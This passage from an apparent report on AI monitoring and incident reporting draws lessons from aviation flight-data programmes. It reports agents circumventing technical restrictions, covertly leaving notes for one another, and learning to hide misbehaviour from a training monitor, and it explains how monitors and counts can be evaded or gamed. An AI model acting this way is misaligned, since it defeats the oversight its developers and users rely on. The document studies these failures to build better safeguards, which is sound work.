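Gupta and colleagues still improved a monitor by giving it a list of categories drawn from 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, all with human drivers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 54 to 71 per cent on similar videos and from 70 to 78 per cent on videos from a different collection. Its warnings came an average of 0.61 seconds before the event, which is enough time for an automatic brake to respond but not for a person.

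Gupta and colleagues conclude that there is "no single canonical failure taxonomy", because different methods can divide the same failures in equally reasonable ways. A company could file a crash in fog under poor visibility or under following too closely, and the better choice depends on whether it is trying to improve the car's sensors or its driving. A search can suggest categories, but people still have to choose a set and keep to it if they want to compare one year with the next.

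### Failures that appeared only in use

Companies can also find unknown failures by releasing a system to a few people and watching closely. OpenAI did this with an internal model built for long tasks. The model had gone through the existing evaluations, but OpenAI paused access after finding that it sometimes got around technical restrictions to finish a task. Earlier models had usually stopped at such restrictions.

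OpenAI then turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to check. To test these safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the following weeks.

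OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate, and the replay used the kinds of failure that had inspired the safeguards. Monitors also help only where somebody runs them, and OpenAI had not run them in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Fixed categories or open search?

A company that counts access violations with one definition and one monitor can compare August with September, measure the monitor's errors on labelled sessions, and tell an engineer to respond to a severe case within 15 minutes. It can't do any of this for a group that appeared in one run of a search, because nobody has yet decided what belongs in the group or how large it must be to matter. Anthropic doesn't take automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

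The definition of an access violation covers only what its writer imagined, so an ordinary access list would have missed the message board at OpenAI. So many agents used the July board that a search comparing their actions with those of other agents might well have found it. The first few notes in May would have been much harder to find.

The main weakness of undirected search is that it can miss rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 session in 100,000, and a company sorts a million sessions into 1,000 equal groups. Only ten sessions contain the failure, and even if all ten land in the same group, they make up 1 per cent of it. If a model summarises that group from a sample of 50 sessions, the sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, and the summary will mostly describe the other sessions.

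The company can improve these odds by searching a narrower set of sessions, as Anthropic did when it looked only at conversations where Claude operated a computer. If all the failures occur in the 1 per cent of sessions where an agent can change live systems, a million of those sessions would contain 1,000 failures, enough to form a group of their own. But choosing that 1 per cent requires a fixed category, and the search won't find anything outside that category.

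Searching thousands of groups also turns up some that grew by chance. If an analyst investigates every group whose growth would occur by chance only 1 time in 100, 3,000 stable groups will produce about 30 false leads per search.

One could try to avoid the choice by asking a capable model to flag anything worrying. The evidence that this works is mixed. Sheahan's judges found varied problems without a list, and newer models did better than older ones. But when Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history to find the answer, the model labeled this "a routine investigation step" until they described the exploit to it. Anthropic saw the opposite error with badly worded questions, which led a model to find fault with everything. Nobody can measure what share of the flags are correct without a definition of "worrying", so they are better treated as leads to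 investigate than as alarms.

Daily alarms should therefore use fixed categories, with regular searches to find what those categories leave out. If one reviewer spent an hour on each of the eight most unusual groups, the searches would add only eight hours to the 46 that graded alarms took in the earlier example.

### From a found pattern to a defined event

A pattern becomes useful for monitoring once people can recognise and count it consistently. The table gives a hypothetical example in which a search finds agents leaving notes for one another.

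| Step | In the example | Evidence for AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A search shows many agents writing short notes to a server meant for software packages | Shown: Clio found networks of accounts, and Zhong and colleagues found a new benchmark flaw |
| Interpret | People read 20 cases and establish that the agents are exchanging information | Shown in individual cases, without a published rate of false leads |
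| Define | An event occurs when a session reads what another session wrote, outside the channels on its access list | Shown: Zhong and colleagues wrote exact rules for cheating, and OpenAI wrote new evaluations |
| Test | Analysts measure recall and false alarms on sessions that they didn't use to write the definition | Partly shown, mostly on benchmarks or on failures like the original ones |
| Count | A monitor gives a monthly rate per 1,000 sessions | Partly shown: OpenAI measured unauthorised communication in a past training run, but an incident had revealed the pattern |
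| Review | Analysts check the definition whenever the model or its tools change, and correct or retire it | Partly shown: Clio found errors in existing classifiers, but Tamkin and colleagues don't measure whether corrections helped |

Testing is the step most likely to give false confidence. Zhong and colleagues raised the AUROC of weaker judge models by up to 6.5 percentage points by adding descriptions of the cheating they had found to the models' instructions, but they tested this on the same benchmark the descriptions came from. The dashcam monitor is stronger evidence because its categories also helped on a different collection of videos, though driving footage differs greatly from an agent's text and tool calls.

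If a definition passes this test, a monitor can recognise the pattern, but the pattern may not predict a serious failure. To find out whether it does, the company could first apply the new definition to its old records. It might find that agents had been leaving notes for months before anyone noticed, and it could check whether anything serious followed.

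## Who decides what counts as a standard event, and what happens once it is counted?

A company can test a new definition on its own sessions, but it may have had too few serious failures to learn much. Several companies together would have more, provided they all counted the same thing. European airlines and regulators deal with this by sharing a list of accident types and some rules for detecting danger, while each airline sets most of its own thresholds. Lawmakers have also begun to define reportable AI incidents, mostly in terms of harm that has already happened.

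### Shared accident types, local thresholds

A joint team from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, maintains a common list of accident and incident categories. The list includes all four accident types in EOFDM's method. Some categories group near misses with the accidents they could have become. "Controlled flight into terrain" includes near collisions with the ground, and "mid-air collision" includes collision-avoidance alerts and cases in which two aircraft came too close.

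Two voluntary groups in Europe turn these categories into rules for software. EOFDM has a catalogue of more than eighty entries. EAFDM, which consists only of regulators, lists 16 indicators in *Developing Standardised FDM-Based Indicators* (2016). Eight concern runway excursions, six concern loss of control, and the other two accident types have one each. EAFDM aims to get every airline to watch for the same common dangers, including any that an airline might not consider a priority.

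| Part of the indicator | Common to all airlines | Left to each airline |
|---|---|---|
| Accident type | The category from the shared list | Which other dangers to monitor |
| Trigger | The combination of conditions | The limits in those conditions, sometimes within a suggested range |
| Phase of flight | No common definition, because software divides flights differently | Where each phase begins and ends |
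| Severity | Suggested measurements | The thresholds for each grade |

One indicator looks for aircraft that are still unstable shortly before landing. It might cover the descent from 150 feet to 50 feet, which takes about ten seconds. The software raises an event if the aircraft is not set up for landing, points too far from the runway's direction, flies too fast or too slowly, descends too quickly, or banks too steeply. EAFDM suggests a bank limit of 7 or 10 degrees. If one airline chooses 7 and another chooses 10, a bank of 8 degrees counts as an event only at the first, so their counts would not be comparable, as with long flares.

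EAFDM doesn't want to standardise everything, because aircraft, airports and procedures differ, and each airline is responsible for managing its own risks. The standard indicators cover broad events, so airlines still need specialised ones alongside them. Even the standard ones depend on each airline's software. For example, if the software doesn't classify an abandoned take-off as a flight, it will never apply the rule for abandoned take-offs.

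### What airlines did with the shared documents

In 2019 EASA assessed how many European airlines knew about and used EOFDM's documents (project EVT.0009), and it published the results as *Evaluation of the relevance and the effectiveness of the EOFDM Best-Practices Documents* (2021). EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-02* (2024) summarises the main findings. Many small and medium-sized airlines had only enough resources to comply with the rules. They had few staff, whose technical knowledge was limited, so they relied on predefined events and paid other companies to process their data. Some airlines' equipment did not record the values that EOFDM's rules need, or did not record them well enough.

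EASA's inspections found similar problems. One airline didn't know what share of its flights supplied data, another used standard rules that didn't match its own procedures, and a third had no rules for some phases of flight. EASA gives these as examples and doesn't say how common they were. Inspectors often couldn't formally object, because the official guidance set no minimum performance.

Before EASA's 2025 decision, EOFDM had published several hundred pages of free advice, and large airlines had been legally required to monitor flights since 2008. EASA concluded that promoting good practice was not enough, so the decision added minimum standards. Airlines had a large say in those standards. Aeroplane operators and their associations made 95 of the 133 comments on the draft, and a review group drawn mostly from industry helped EASA answer them and relaxed several conditions. People who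 run monitoring programmes know what is practical, but they also have a reason to prefer rules that are easy to meet.

The same could happen to a shared catalogue of AI events. A large developer could build monitors for every entry, while a small deployer would probably switch on whatever monitors its supplier provided.

### What AI laws make reportable

Legal definitions of AI incidents determine which events a company must report to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues quote the main definitions. The table separates harm that has already happened from conditions that might lead to it.

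| Definition | Harm already done | Conditions before harm | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious incident" (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | None | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| "Critical safety incident" (California's SB 53) | Death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or after loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
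| "AI incident" (OECD) | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | None, though the OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for events that could lead to an incident | None, because it is not a law |

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version applied only to disasters that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to manage the most serious risks, partly by reporting incidents.

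The European definition of a serious incident requires that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed results. A breach of fundamental-rights law comes closest to an exceedance, because a company can break a legal limit before anyone can show what damage it did, while the other results are plainly harms. An agent that used a stolen password to delete a worthless folder would not cause a serious incident, even though it clearly broke its access rules.

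California's law goes further, but only for deception, the one condition that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. The part of the definition that covers model weights (the numbers that make a model work) requires death or bodily injury, so a theft that hurt nobody would not meet it. The 24-hour deadline concerns future harm, but it applies only to events that already meet the definition.

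The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard that condition could be to apply. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so the intrusion would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour". The agents were taking a test meant to elicit hacking but not secret message boards, so lawyers could disagree about whether the exclusion applied. The warnings in May and June would be even harder to fit into the definition.

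### The missing reports of near misses

Aviation, medicine and other mature fields collect reports before harm occurs. ICAO's rules call for no-blame investigations of near misses, and Basel II, an international framework for bank regulation, treats data on near misses as part of managing risk. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Of the eleven AI developers whose public safety frameworks they reviewed, only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, though those documents don't show everything the companies do internally.

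Some people want to close this gap by law. Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to make companies report every incident and near miss, regardless of severity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on AI policy, and one of its criteria is whether incident reporting explicitly covers near misses or precursors of major risks.

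Separating counting from reporting could keep regulators from getting more reports than they can read. An airline keeps most of its events to itself and reports only certain occurrences individually. EAFDM also describes a data summary, in which an airline gives its activity over a period and the number and severity of selected events. An AI developer could similarly submit a monthly count of access violations per 1,000 sessions, with full reports only for the worst cases. The regulator would then have the denominator that public incident databases lack.

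Someone also has to decide what counts as one incident. Suppose a faulty update makes a model delete files for 500 customers, who each lose £200. No single customer has suffered serious harm to property, but together they have lost £100,000. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms deal with this by adding together related incidents that share a root cause. Sidhu and colleagues list the question as an open problem for AI, along with how to distinguish a near miss from an incident.

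Companies may also withhold reports that can be used against them. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU's AI reporting system by separating reporting from liability and using independent investigators, as aviation does. The paper warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential aviation reporting system on the regulator's behalf (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025), so pilots send their reports to an agency that doesn't regulate them.

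This protection has limits. EAFDM's *Good Practice on the Oversight of Flight Data Monitoring Programmes* (2015) allows an airline to use flight data as part of the case for punishing a pilot for gross negligence, or when a serious safety concern continues, after the safety manager has assessed it. Without such an exception, a company could report the same dangerous practice every month and never have to stop it.

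### When a count becomes a target

Even when nobody is punished for an event, people who know it is counted may try to lower the count rather than reduce the danger. This is often called Goodhart's law.

The easiest way to reduce the event count is to change the definition. In the earlier example of five landings, a threshold of 1.8g produced four events. Raising it to 2.5g would leave one, even though the landings were just as hard. EASA describes an airline that set its thresholds so far from normal procedures that events hardly ever occurred. The airline couldn't calculate any trends and missed the chance to notice small deviations while they were growing. EASA calls this bad practice but doesn't say that the airline did it to look good, so the case is weak evidence that counting events leads airlines to loosen their thresholds. In response, the new European guidance recommends core events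 that detect deviations beyond normal practice, not only occurrences that an airline already has to report.

Another way is to avoid the counted event by taking on a different risk. A pilot who wants to avoid a hard-landing event could hold the aircraft just above the runway until it settles gently, but this long flare uses more runway and raises the risk of an overrun. The airline would see only the improvement in hard landings unless it also counted long flares.

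A company can also lower its count by monitoring less. California requires developers to report certain kinds of deception, but a developer that never monitors for deception will find nothing to report. A reporting duty therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring.

If a company penalises a model in training whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by behaving just as badly in a way the monitor misses. The penalty alone doesn't favour one over the other. Experiments have found that a model trained this way can learn to hide the signs of misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave.

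If a monitor flags fewer sessions after training, the behaviour may have become rarer or the monitor may be missing more of it, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose 1 per cent of sessions contain the behaviour and the monitor's recall is 90 per cent, so it flags 0.9 per cent of sessions (ignoring false alarms). After training, it flags 0.18 per cent. The true rate could have fallen to 0.2 per cent with recall unchanged, or it could still be 1 per cent with recall down to 18 per cent.

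### Protecting the measure

The company could keep a second monitor out of training. Suppose this monitor reads server logs instead of the model's text and catches half of the cases, so before training it flags 0.5 per cent of sessions. After training, this figure should fall to 0.1 per cent if the behaviour has become rarer, but stay near 0.5 per cent if the model has only learned to disguise what it writes. The test fails if the disguise also hides the behaviour from the second monitor, so the two monitors should rely on different evidence.

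The data also have to stay separate in practice. If the company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest rate on the second monitor, it starts to select for models whose events that monitor misses. This selects much more weakly than training does, but the effect could add up over many releases. The company could keep a third monitor for occasional audits and have people outside the training team run it.

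Measures are harder to game when they are secret. A regulator could publish the general kinds of behaviour it wants companies to count but keep some exact rules and thresholds secret. Secrecy may also help with models, since a published definition can end up in a later model's training text. However, companies can't compare figures if they don't know how the others counted. In aviation, secret rules could also damage the trust that monitoring depends on, because airlines often run it under agreements with their pilots. A sensible compromise is to show the full rules to an independent body. Under the new European guidance, airlines will have to give their regulator documentation of their monitoring rules on request.

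Periodic revision keeps a definition current. EAFDM published its indicators in 2013, revised them in 2016 and intends to keep updating them. Official guidance has been updated more slowly. The outdated examples in EASA's guidance for aeroplanes came mainly from a 2008 document. AI definitions could go out of date much sooner. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of technologies written before the transformer, the design behind current language models.

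Revising event definitions often makes counts hard to compare over time and lets a company drop an event just as its figures worsen. A company could reduce that temptation by setting revision dates in advance and, as with a new monitor, using the old and new definitions together for a while. If it wants to retire an event because the count has reached zero, someone outside the company should first check whether the behaviour has stopped or is just no longer being flagged.
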